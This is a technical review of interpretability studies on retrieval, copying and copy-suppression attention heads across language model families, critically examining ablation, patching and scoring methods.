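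Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models to draw a box around an object described in words. They scored each head by its total attention to the image patches inside the correct box while the model wrote the box's coordinates. Across eleven models, masking the top 20 heads, or about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. Masking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still produced validly formatted boxes, but in the wrong places.

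The eight versions of the score that were tested differ in three choices: whether to measure attention from the prompt or from the output, whether to add up attention or count only the most attended token, and how to combine examples. Only the first choice mattered much. Measuring attention from the output found heads whose removal did more damage.

This seems to conflict with the success of QRscore, which measures attention from the question. But when Zhang and colleagues began measuring attention from the question instead of the output, they also stopped requiring an exact match, and that second change may account for more of their improvement. Text and images could also differ in this respect.

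*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) shows that the heads a method finds depend on the tokens from which attention is measured. In Qwen3-VL-8B, changing those tokens left a median of 49 of the top 100 heads in common, while repeating the same method on different halves of the data left 96 to 99 in common.

The gap between reading and writing appears with images too. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models several pictures and a question about one of them. They ranked heads by how reliably each head's attention picked out the right picture, and again by how well a small network trained on the head's output alone could identify that picture. In four models from the InternVL and Qwen families, the two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads.

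A trained network may recover information that the model never uses, so the second ranking does not prove that a head's output matters. Ablation helps test whether it does. Removing heads that appeared in both lists affected the models' answers most consistently, while the effect of removing heads from only one list was harder to distinguish from that of removing random heads.

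## Whether retrieval heads match between model families

Researchers have found retrieval heads in every model family they have searched, but the heads could still work differently in each. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported near-zero correlations between families, but this does not settle the question because they paired heads by number, and the numbering is arbitrary. More recent studies compare properties that do not depend on the numbering, such as which tasks fail without the heads. Their main experiments use open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

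### Which tasks fail without the heads

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight fact-extraction tasks built from 10-K filings, the annual reports US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. For each task in each model, they ranked QRHeads, which attend to the relevant passage while the model reads the question. They then ablated the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

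The invented numbers below show how such results might look for one model on three tasks. Each is a drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task used to choose the heads (invented) | Fall on "auditor" | Fall on "headquarters" | Fall on "revenue" | Average (disruptiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Headquarters | 30 | 5 | 55 | 30 |
| Revenue | 50 | 15 | 85 | 50 |
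| Average (fragility) | 40 | 10 | 70 | |

Ablating one task's heads also reduced performance on many of the other tasks in the same model, so the eight tasks seem to draw on a common pool of heads.

Anand and colleagues compared models using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to another model's results accounts for. For disruptiveness, $R^2$ was only 0.02 to 0.15 after they controlled for the number of heads removed, so knowing which task's heads do the most damage in one model barely helps predict which do the most damage in another. For fragility, $R^2$ was 0.18 to 0.59. Tasks that collapse in one model are somewhat more likely to collapse in another, but the strength of this link varies widely between pairs of models.

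Anand and colleagues conclude that different models use different populations of heads to extract facts, but that the same tasks are vulnerable across models. The low correlation for disruptiveness only weakly supports the claim that the heads differ. If all eight tasks share a pool of heads, their head groups may be about equally disruptive, and noise could then keep the correlation low even between models with very similar heads.

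The number of tasks is also small. If each correlation rests on one point per task, $R^2$ would have to be about 0.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Most of the $R^2$ range reported for fragility is below that.

The same tasks might also fail first in different model families for reasons that have little to do with retrieval heads. A task that requires an exact figure from a dense table could be the first to fail under any kind of damage. Removing random heads and checking whether the same tasks fail first would help separate these explanations.

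The activation-patching result is stronger. After ablating the QRHeads, Anand and colleagues restored the heads' normal outputs and recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability. Restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads in the same layers did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the QRHeads carry information about the answer, whether or not they correspond between models.

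### How far one model's tasks share heads

The common pool may partly reflect the choice of tasks, which all involve finding a fact in the same kind of document. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared more varied tasks and found less sharing. Most realistic tasks had retrieval scores similar to those of their synthetic versions, with a cosine similarity above 0.66. The similarity was much lower between question answering and citing the right document, and lowest between question answering and attending to the passage that supports a summary.

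*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) found a similar effect in models that process sound and images. A string of digits engaged largely the same heads in audio as in an image, but a different kind of target engaged a partly different set. Which heads a model uses therefore seems to depend more on the kind of target than on its format. Two models could look more or less alike depending on the task researchers use to compare them.

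### Retrieval heads and rotary positions

Cengizhan Bayram, an independent researcher, tested in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* whether the way a model encodes position affects its retrieval heads. With rotary embeddings, each pair of query and key dimensions turns at its own speed. For a head with $d$ dimensions, pair $i$ turns by

$$\theta^{-2i/d}$$

radians per token, where $\theta$ is a base that the developer chooses. The fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens. With 128 dimensions, the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens when $\theta$ is 10,000, and about 2.6 million when it is 500,000.

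Developers often raise $\theta$ to help a model handle longer texts. If this prevented retrieval heads from forming, models with a larger $\theta$ should have fewer of them. Bayram gave four models the same needle tests and used a simplified retrieval score with a threshold of 0.1.

| Model | $\theta$ | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads | Difference in query weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% | +0.47 (not significant) |
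| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% | +0.07 (not significant) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% | −0.49 |

The counts give no sign that a larger $\theta$ prevents retrieval heads, but they do not show that it creates them either, because the two Llama models also differ in training data, amount of training, tokeniser and attention design, as Bayram acknowledges. The counts also vary with the random choice of tests, from 33 to 42 in Llama-2 and from 47 to 50 in Llama-3.1.

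The last column gives the difference in query weight size between retrieval heads and other heads, in standard deviations. Some earlier work treats dimensions with small query weights as little used. Retrieval heads had smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen but larger ones in OLMo. In Llama-2 the difference looked almost as large as in OLMo, but it was not significant once Bayram accounted for differences between layers. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 have the same $\theta$, so $\theta$ alone cannot explain the pattern.

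The results in Qwen and OLMo were still opposite when Bayram chose the heads with a stricter copying score, even though the two methods selected few of the same heads. The overlap was 0.47 in OLMo and 0.22 in Qwen, where 1 would mean identical lists.

The weights differ, but the heads may still do the same thing, because a head's key weights can cancel out a change in its query weights. Four models are also too few to show whether the difference comes from the model family, the training data or something else.

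### A dependence shared by five models

Bayram found more agreement between families by removing particular dimensions from the heads. In OLMo-2, zeroing the 16 slowest-turning dimensions in each of the top 30 retrieval heads lowered accuracy on the needle test from 1.00 to 0.885. Zeroing the 32 slowest lowered it to 0.175, compared with 0.98 for 32 random dimensions. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads in the same layers had no effect.

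In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 16 slow dimensions lowered accuracy much further, to an average of 0.31. Bayram then repeated the experiment on half the detected heads in each of five models, adding Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. In all five, removing the slowest dimensions did significantly more damage than removing the fastest. This is some of the best evidence that retrieval heads in different families share part of their mechanism.

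If retrieval heads in different model families all rely on the slow rotary dimensions, that is only weak evidence that they share a whole algorithm. Fast dimensions rotate many times between a question and a needle thousands of tokens away, so they are a poor guide to whether the two match. Any head that searches by content over that distance would probably need the slow dimensions, whatever the rest of its algorithm.

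Bayram does not claim that the effect is stronger in some models than in others. In Mistral, the fall in recall grew from almost nothing when 31% of the detected heads were changed to 0.69 when all of them were. The results also depended on the score used to detect heads. With the simplified score, removing slow dimensions from Mistral's supposedly unrelated heads also badly damaged recall, whereas with the stricter copying score, only removing them from the retrieval heads did.

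Masking whole heads also gave different results in two families. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 1.00 to zero, but masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it only to 0.58. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect in either model. Qwen might depend less on its retrieval heads, or the simplified score might have missed some important ones.

In all of these tests, the model has to produce a random five-character code, and most of the interventions use texts of no more than 4,096 tokens. Bayram also notes that no one else has reproduced the results.

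### Retrieval heads during OLMo-2's training

Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints from one OLMo-2 training run, covering 84 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose quickly to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form abruptly and late in training.

This conclusion is doubtful because the finished model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads, about as many as the checkpoints before the sudden rise. Either the count fell after the last checkpoint in the series, or the two sets of counts are not comparable. A second stage of training, which the 45 checkpoints do not cover, is one possible cause of a fall.

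The first OLMo-2 checkpoint already has about 100 retrieval heads, so those must have formed within the first 84 billion tokens. In Pythia, name movers and copy-suppression heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. Finding out when the first retrieval heads formed in OLMo-2 would require much earlier checkpoints. Measuring recall at each checkpoint would show whether the extra heads made the model better at retrieval.

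### Training a model against its masked version

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve models on long texts. Their method, RetMask, has three steps:

1. Find the model's retrieval heads with the original retrieval score and make a copy of the model with those heads masked.
2. Have both versions respond to the same ordinary user requests.
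3. Train the model to prefer the intact version's responses over the masked version's.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of one response relative to another while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If $y_w$ is the intact version's response to request $x$ and $y_l$ is the masked version's, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

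Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the original.

Ma and Okazaki tested four models from three families on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks. For comparison, they trained each model against a copy with the same number of other heads masked. The table shows RetMask's average advantage in HELMET points, calculated from their results at each text length. These range from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens for Llama and Qwen, and from 8,000 to 64,000 for Olmo.

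| Model | Advantage over the original model | Advantage over training with other heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.95 | 1.17 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.28 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.39 | 0.50 |

RetMask improved all four models. Ma and Okazaki corrected an error in their Olmo experiments, so earlier versions of those results are unreliable. At 128,000 tokens, Llama's largest relative gains were in writing with citations (from 3.09 to 5.25) and ranking passages (from 13.73 to 18.16).

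Ma and Okazaki link the size of the gain to how retrieval is distributed across each model's heads. In Llama-3.1, a few heads have high scores and most have very low ones. In Qwen3 and Olmo-3-Instruct, retrieval is spread over more heads. Ma and Okazaki suggest that when these two models lose their top heads, the remaining heads compensate. The masked version's responses are then less flawed, and the model has less to learn from the contrast.

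This explanation fits the first column of the table but not the second. The advantage of masking retrieval heads over masking other heads is largest in Olmo-3-Instruct, where retrieval is spread out. The second column arguably measures the retrieval heads' contribution better, because it removes the general effects of preference training.

The evidence for the link also comes from only three comparable models. Olmo-3-Think reasons before it answers, which affects its retrieval scores, so Ma and Okazaki do not compare its distribution directly with the others. They used a threshold of 0.1 for Llama and 0.05 for the other models.

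The clearest evidence that RetMask affects the heads it targets comes from Llama, where training raised the average score of the 40 masked heads by 0.051 and that of the other heads by only 0.001. The training requests averaged just 64 tokens, so training on short texts can strengthen heads that matter for long ones.

The Qwen results also show that a model's family is a poor guide to how it organises retrieval. Ma and Okazaki found retrieval more spread out in Qwen3-8B than in Llama-3.1, while Bayram found it highly concentrated in Qwen2.5-7B, where 86% of heads scored exactly zero. The two studies used different scores, so the method may explain part of the contrast.

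### Heads that change at each step

A fixed list of retrieval heads might be the wrong thing to compare. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues checked every head at each step while five models recited a needle. They counted a head as active at a step if it met both conditions of the original retrieval score, then compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most often.

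| Model | Average active heads per step | Heads active at least once | Overlap with the fixed top 20 | Approximate share of active heads in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 73% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 63% |

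Lin and colleagues take the low overlap to mean that a fixed list misses much of what happens at each step. But their overlap measure divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one, so it is low whenever one list is much longer than the other. If a model has 6 active heads and all of them are in the top 20, the overlap is still only 0.30.

The last column of the table corrects for this with a rough estimate calculated from the published averages. In each model, around two-thirds or more of the active heads are in the fixed top 20.

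The same problem affects a check with longer lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap fell to 0.124 when Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with the top 100. They interpret this as evidence that the active heads are not simply rotating within a larger fixed pool. But with only 13 active heads per step, the overlap with a list of 100 cannot exceed 0.13, so at least 95% of the active heads must come from the top 100, which is about a tenth of the model's heads.

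These figures are consistent with a fixed pool of heads that are active at different steps. The pool is larger than the usual short lists, and most of its heads are inactive at any given step.

### Whether other heads can take over

Lin and colleagues also argue that the active heads are irreplaceable. At each step, they found the active heads, masked them and generated the token again. In Llama-3.1-8B, this damaged recall far more than masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list.

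The comparison favours the active heads because the researchers reselected them at each step, choosing those that attended to the token the model was about to copy. The result shows that recall depends on whichever heads are copying at the time, but not that those heads belong to a different population from those on the fixed list.

In another experiment, they masked a growing number of active heads and looked for others that became active in response. Once they had masked at least five, between 4.5 and 7 of the newly active heads came from the fixed top 20 on average. Accuracy still fell to zero by the time they had masked 20, so some self-repair occurs but not enough to preserve recall.

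Lin and colleagues also trained a small network on each model's final hidden state to predict which heads were active. Its F1 scores were similar across all five models, ranging from 0.80 to 0.86. Part of this accuracy is expected, because the final hidden state determines the next token and a head counts as active only if it attends to that token.

They also found a strong correlation with the heads active two steps later, and suggest that the model plans its retrieval. A simpler explanation is that a model partway through reciting a needle has few plausible ways to continue.

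### Retrieval heads in five languages

A fixed pool of retrieval heads could still differ between languages. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) ran the needle test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. They translated the needles into each language and hid them in text from that language's Wikipedia.

| Model | Heads counted | Found in all five languages | Found in only one |
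|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 203 of 784 | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 of 1,024 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5 (3B) | 212 of 1,024 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

These totals are much higher than Wu and colleagues' because Patel and colleagues counted every head with a score of at least 0.01, a tenth of the original threshold. The low threshold may also exaggerate the number of language-specific heads. A head that scores 0.011 in German and 0.009 in every other language would count as specific to German, although its scores are nearly the same.

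Most of Phi's language-specific heads were specific to English. Patel and colleagues report a rough link between the amount of non-English training data and the share of heads common to several languages. With three models, this link is only a hypothesis.

### Retrieval-transition heads

Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that retrieve information in one language while the model answers in another. If the needle contains "sun" and the model is writing "Sonne" in German, the retrieval-transition score counts a head that attends to "sun", but the original score does not.

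Patel and colleagues used another language model to match words between languages. When they checked its English–Chinese matches against human annotations, it had found 89% of the correct matches, but about a third of its proposed matches were wrong.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-15 lists from the two scores shared only two heads each for English, German and Swahili, six for Chinese and none for Afrikaans. The top-50 lists overlapped more, sharing 25 to 30 heads, compared with about 3 expected by chance. As with QRHeads, the two scores select related groups of heads but rank them differently.

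Retrieval-transition heads and ordinary retrieval heads also tend to be in different layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest retrieval-transition heads are mostly in layers 14 to 23 of 28, while 18 of the top 50 ordinary retrieval heads are in the last three layers. Patel and colleagues report a similar pattern in other models.

Park and colleagues, who studied how models find the right picture among several, also found a match in position. The image retrieval heads were in the same middle layers in four InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models. They note that different organisations trained the two families on different data. However, InternVL3.5 models of this shape use Qwen3 as their language model, so the positions may match because both families derive from Qwen3.

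Patel and colleagues tested how much the multilingual heads matter by masking 25 at a time while the model reasoned through questions from MMLU-ProX, a multilingual multiple-choice exam. Each question and its answer were in the same language. The table shows average accuracy over five languages.

| Heads masked | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| 25 random | 36.1% | 25.5% |
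| 25 retrieval | 28.8% | 12.1% |
| 25 retrieval-transition | 17.9% | 8.6% |

Retrieval-transition heads matter even in tasks that involve no translation. On school mathematics problems, masking them lowered Llama's accuracy by 54 points, about two and a half times the drop from masking ordinary retrieval heads.

The effects differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. In Qwen, masking retrieval-transition heads lowered accuracy by 33.5 points in German and 29.1 in Afrikaans, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for ordinary retrieval heads. In English, Chinese and Swahili, masking either group had similar effects. In Llama, masking retrieval-transition heads lowered accuracy in Chinese less than masking ordinary retrieval heads did.

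German and Afrikaans accuracy fell to between 1% and 7% in both models. MMLU-ProX questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%. The models had probably stopped giving usable answers in many cases, which fits Patel and colleagues' observation that masking these heads made the models' language less coherent. The heads may therefore help a model write in the target language as well as retrieve information.

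## How copying and suppressing heads compete when a prompt contradicts learned facts

If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, a model can copy "London" from the prompt or recall "Warsaw" from its training. In most text, copying and recall give the same answer, because a passage that names a capital usually names the right one. A false statement makes the answers differ, so researchers can see which heads favour each answer and how strengthening or weakening those heads affects the model's output.

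### Memory heads and in-context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, producing almost 63,000 prompts like the one about Poland. Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital 26% of the time and the true one 43% of the time. It was more likely to give the true capital if the country appeared often in its training data. Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, also gave the true capital more often.

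To find the heads involved, they compared each head's direct logit attribution for the two cities. They called heads that favour the true capital memory heads and heads that favour the false one in-context heads. They then chose one head of each type and multiplied that head's value vectors by a constant. A constant above 1 strengthens the head, and a negative constant reverses its output.

Reversing the memory head, L15H7, raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86% and cut the share of true ones from 43% to 4%. Strengthening it raised the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%. Strengthening the in-context head raised the share of false capitals by about 12 points.

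Yu and colleagues concluded that L15H7 promotes geographical information because they found many place names when they converted the main output directions of its OV matrix into tokens. However, the sign of each direction in this decomposition is arbitrary, so the place names show the topic of the head's output but not whether the head raises or lowers their logits.

Another of their results fits copy suppression at least as well. With L15H7 reversed, 57,440 answers began by repeating the prompt's wording, "The capital of", followed by the country, up from 7,961 before the change. If the head normally suppresses copying, reversing it should make the model copy more of the prompt, including words unrelated to geography.

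The effect did not carry over to other subjects. On CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts from many fields with false alternatives, the same changes to the same heads made both the true and the false answers less common.

### Heads that lower the false answer

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used CounterFact to build prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts each, using only facts that each model completed correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small preferred the false answer in 96% of cases.

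In GPT-2 small, the heads that most favoured the false answer included L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the three name movers from the IOI task. The two negative heads from that task, L10H7 and L11H10, favoured the fact and together accounted for about 70% of all the heads' contributions towards it.

Both groups of heads attended mainly to the false word. On average, L10H7 lowered that word's logit by 1.13 and L11H10 by 1.05, more than any other head in the model. These two heads added less to the fact's logit than the average head in their layers. In GPT-2 small, they therefore favour the fact by suppressing the false word rather than by recalling the fact.

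Ortu and colleagues then took the attention weight from the last position to the false word in each of these heads and multiplied it by 5. This raised the share of factual answers in GPT-2 small from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised the share from 30% to 50%. Removing both heads from GPT-2 small cut the share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

### Why a true statement separates the two explanations

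These results fit two explanations. The heads might selectively suppress statements that conflict with what the model has learned, or they might suppress any word the model is about to copy, as L10H7 does on ordinary text. Under either explanation, strengthening the heads should produce more factual answers on prompts that contain a falsehood, because the word the model is about to copy is also the false one.

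In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the explanations by replacing the false statement in the prompt with a true one. They told the model that Apple developed the iPhone, then asked it to complete the same sentence.

| Statement in the prompt | If the heads suppress only falsehoods | If the heads suppress any copying |
|---|---|---|
| False ("Google") | Strengthening them lowers "Google", so accuracy rises | Strengthening them lowers "Google", so accuracy rises |
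| True ("Apple") | They have nothing to suppress, so accuracy stays the same | Strengthening them lowers "Apple", so accuracy falls |

The researchers first repeated the original study's experiments on the same two models and heads, and got mostly the same results. Unlike in the original study, a multiplier of 10 worked slightly better than 5 in GPT-2 small, producing 52.7% factual answers compared with 50.3%. When they strengthened random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small by up to 10 times, the model still mostly repeated the false statement.

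When the statement was true, accuracy fell steadily as the multiplier rose. GPT-2 small's accuracy was below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy was also below 70% with a multiplier of 10. Most of Pythia-6.9B's other responses were "the" or "also", which suggests that the model could no longer copy the name but could still produce ordinary text.

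This is good evidence against the view that the heads suppress only falsehoods, though they may still suppress falsehoods more strongly than true statements. A multiplier of 10 also takes the heads far outside their normal range, and Campregher and colleagues did not report the random-head comparison for Pythia.

A more precise test would leave the heads at normal strength and measure how much they lower the stated word's logit in matched true and false prompts. When the statement is true, copying and memory support the same word, so the model should predict it more strongly. A head that responds only to upcoming repetition should therefore suppress a true word at least as much as a false one. If it suppressed true words less, that would suggest it is somewhat selective for false ones.

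### How much of the effect is factual recall

The rise to about 50% factual answers makes GPT-2 small look better at recalling facts than it is. In 62.3% of its prompts, the subject contained the answer, as in a question about who develops the Apple A5. The intervention increased attention only to the false word, so the model could still copy "Apple" from the subject.

With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer in 71% of prompts whose subject contained that answer and in 23% of the others. In 45% of the prompts without it, the model gave neither the fact nor the falsehood, so suppressing the false word often left it without a good alternative.

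Pythia-6.9B seems to rely more on memory. Only 28.6% of its prompts had the answer in the subject, and the gap between the two groups was much smaller. In prompts without the answer in the subject, strengthening the heads raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

Campregher and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, replacing "Redefine" with phrases such as "Repeat" or "This is true" did not change which answer each important head promoted. Sentence structure mattered more. Without intervention, the model gave the fact in at most 4% of cases when the statement and the incomplete sentence had the same structure, compared with 3% to 22% when the structures differed. The best multiplier raised these figures to 33–53% for matching structures and 56–77% for different ones. This is consistent with competition from induction heads, which copy more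 reliably when the text before the repeated word is the same.

### Differences between subjects and model sizes

Campregher and colleagues then sorted the prompts by subject type and answer type, such as place, language or organisation. In GPT-2 small, answer type affected the heads' contributions much more than subject type did. Each important head varied in strength but always favoured the same side. The comparison used groups of only 124 prompts.

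Some heads in Pythia-6.9B promoted either the false answer or the fact, depending on the type of answer. L24H5 promoted the false answer when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language. Its average effect over all the prompts was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would miss it. L20H18, one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues had strengthened, had an effect mainly when the answer was not an organisation. Its output directions also corresponded to words for places and languages.

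This may explain why L15H7, which Yu and colleagues found using capital cities, did not work on a broader set of facts. It also means the size of a suppression effect depends on the mix of subjects in the test.

Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they compared only one small model with one large one. The two models come from different families and were tested on different prompts, because each set included only facts that model could state correctly. The researchers acknowledge that testing the effect of size would require several models from one family.

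### In-context and parametric heads

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied the same competition in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked the models questions either with a passage altered to support a false answer or with no passage.

Their method traces the logit of the model's answer back through the network and assigns each component a share of it, called relevance. Positive relevance means that the component supported the answer, and negative relevance means that it opposed it. They scored each head $h$ by

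$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no passage}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\big]$$

where $R_h(y)$ is the head's total positive relevance for answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. The 100 heads with the highest scores are called in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are called parametric heads. The size of each group is therefore the researchers' choice, not a count of two natural types.

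In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 in-context heads harmed answers based on a passage about as much as removing 100 heads selected by their attention, as Wu and colleagues did in their work on retrieval heads. Removing parametric heads mainly harmed answers given from memory. It also made the model slightly more likely to give the false answer from a changed passage, as one would expect if copying and memory compete.

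Removing in-context heads also harmed answers from memory, so the two groups are not fully independent. One reason is that some in-context heads process the question, which the model has to understand with or without a passage.

Another experiment tested what parametric heads write by taking their outputs from a sentence about one person and inserting them into a question about someone else. For example, with outputs from a sentence about Albert Einstein's birth, a model asked about Mike Tyson's occupation answered "physicist". Models answered with the first person's details in 35% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 13% when the outputs came from random heads.

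This is causal evidence that parametric heads carry facts, but nobody has shown that L10H7 carries any. A parametric head in this sense can raise the logit of "Warsaw", whereas a copy-suppression head makes "Warsaw" more likely only by lowering the logit of "London".

The method is poorly suited to finding copy-suppression heads because Kahardipraja and colleagues set negative relevance to zero, so a head that opposes the false answer would get little or no relevance for it. Without a passage, such a head has no false statement to suppress. The study therefore does not show whether Llama, Mistral and Gemma also have heads that favour facts by suppressing copies.

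### Copy-favouring and correct-favouring heads

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared heads in more recent models on a different kind of conflict. Each prompt defines the grammar of a made-up language, so both answers come from the prompt rather than from facts learned in training.

In one example, "big" adds the ending "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt shows that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um", then asks for "big many wug". Applying the rules gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The researchers measured the model's preference by the margin

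$$m = \log p_{\text{correct}} - \log p_{\text{copied}}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each complete answer. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. As with the logit difference in the IOI task, a positive margin means that the model prefers the correct answer.

They used direct logit attribution to choose the five heads in each model that contributed most to each answer. They chose the heads on one set of prompts, silenced them on another, then swapped the two sets. For comparison, they silenced random heads from the same layers and set a threshold at twice the 95th percentile of the random effects. The table shows the results for the copy-favouring heads. The second column is the copied answer's share of the two answers' combined probability before silencing.

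| Model | Copied answer's share | Increase in $m$ | Above the random threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 75% | Between 0.7 and 2.0 | In one of two tests |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9% | Between 0.7 and 2.0 | In both tests |
| OLMo-2-7B, after 168 billion to 1.05 trillion training tokens | Changes during training | Between 0.7 and 2.0 | In both tests |
| Qwen3-8B | Below 1% | 0.06 | No |

In the finished OLMo-2-7B, the heads passed the threshold in only one of the two tests. Silencing the correct-favouring heads lowered the margin by 0.4 to 1.2 nats. The correct-favouring heads passed the threshold in both tests in Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-7B, but in only one test in the Qwen3 models.

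Blocking attention to the copied ending raised Qwen3-8B's margin by 0.87 nats, far more than silencing the five heads did, so the ending does influence the model. Its influence may be spread over more heads, or self-repair may hide the effect of silencing these five. Five heads are also a smaller share of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads than of Pythia-1.4B's 384.

A ceiling effect can't explain the result either, because the margin has no upper limit. Qwen3-8B's margin was already about 8.9, which makes the correct answer thousands of times as likely as the copied one, but removing heads that strongly favoured the copy should still have increased it.

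The selected heads explain only part of the behaviour in every model tested, and no model's five-head sets accounted for half of the effect of blocking the corresponding words in both tests. Yang and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of selected heads in 13 models, which worked no better than doing the same to random heads. The strong control over answers that Yu and colleagues got from one head may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

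In the OLMo-2 checkpoints, the direct contribution of the selected copy-favouring heads to the copied answer peaked at 0.71 nats early in training and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion tokens. Silencing these heads still had as large an effect at 1.05 trillion tokens as at 168 billion, so much of their later effect probably came through later components of the model.

Weakening copying does not enable a model to work out the correct answer. Researchers trained SmolLM2-360M, a small Hugging Face model, with a penalty that almost eliminated ten copy-favouring heads' attention to the conflicting ending. The model still never produced the correct form when it had to write the answer itself. GPT-2 small had a similar problem with facts when its heads suppressed the false word.

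### Telling suppression from promotion

A head can favour the correct answer by raising its logit or by lowering the copied answer's. Both can change the margin between the two logits by the same amount, as these invented heads show. Each logit change is relative to the head's average effect on all tokens, since only differences between logits affect the output probabilities.

| Invented head | Change in correct answer's logit | Change in copied answer's logit | Change in $m$ |
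|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the answer | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Suppresses the copy | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Identifying suppression therefore requires measuring a head's effect on each answer's logit separately. Ortu and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, where L10H7 and L11H10 clearly suppress the copy. For Pythia-6.9B, they reported only the difference between the two logits, so the evidence for suppression comes from the heads' attention to the false word and the later test with true statements. The silencing results for Qwen3 and OLMo-2 are changes in the margin, so they don't establish how the heads that favour the correct answer work.

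Separating each head's output by the words it attends to would also help. In the made-up language, a suppressing head should lower "-um" by attending to that ending in the closest example. A promoting head should raise "-nak", probably by attending to its definition or the word "many". If researchers deleted the closest example, the suppressing head would lose most of its effect, while the promoting head would still raise the correct answer.
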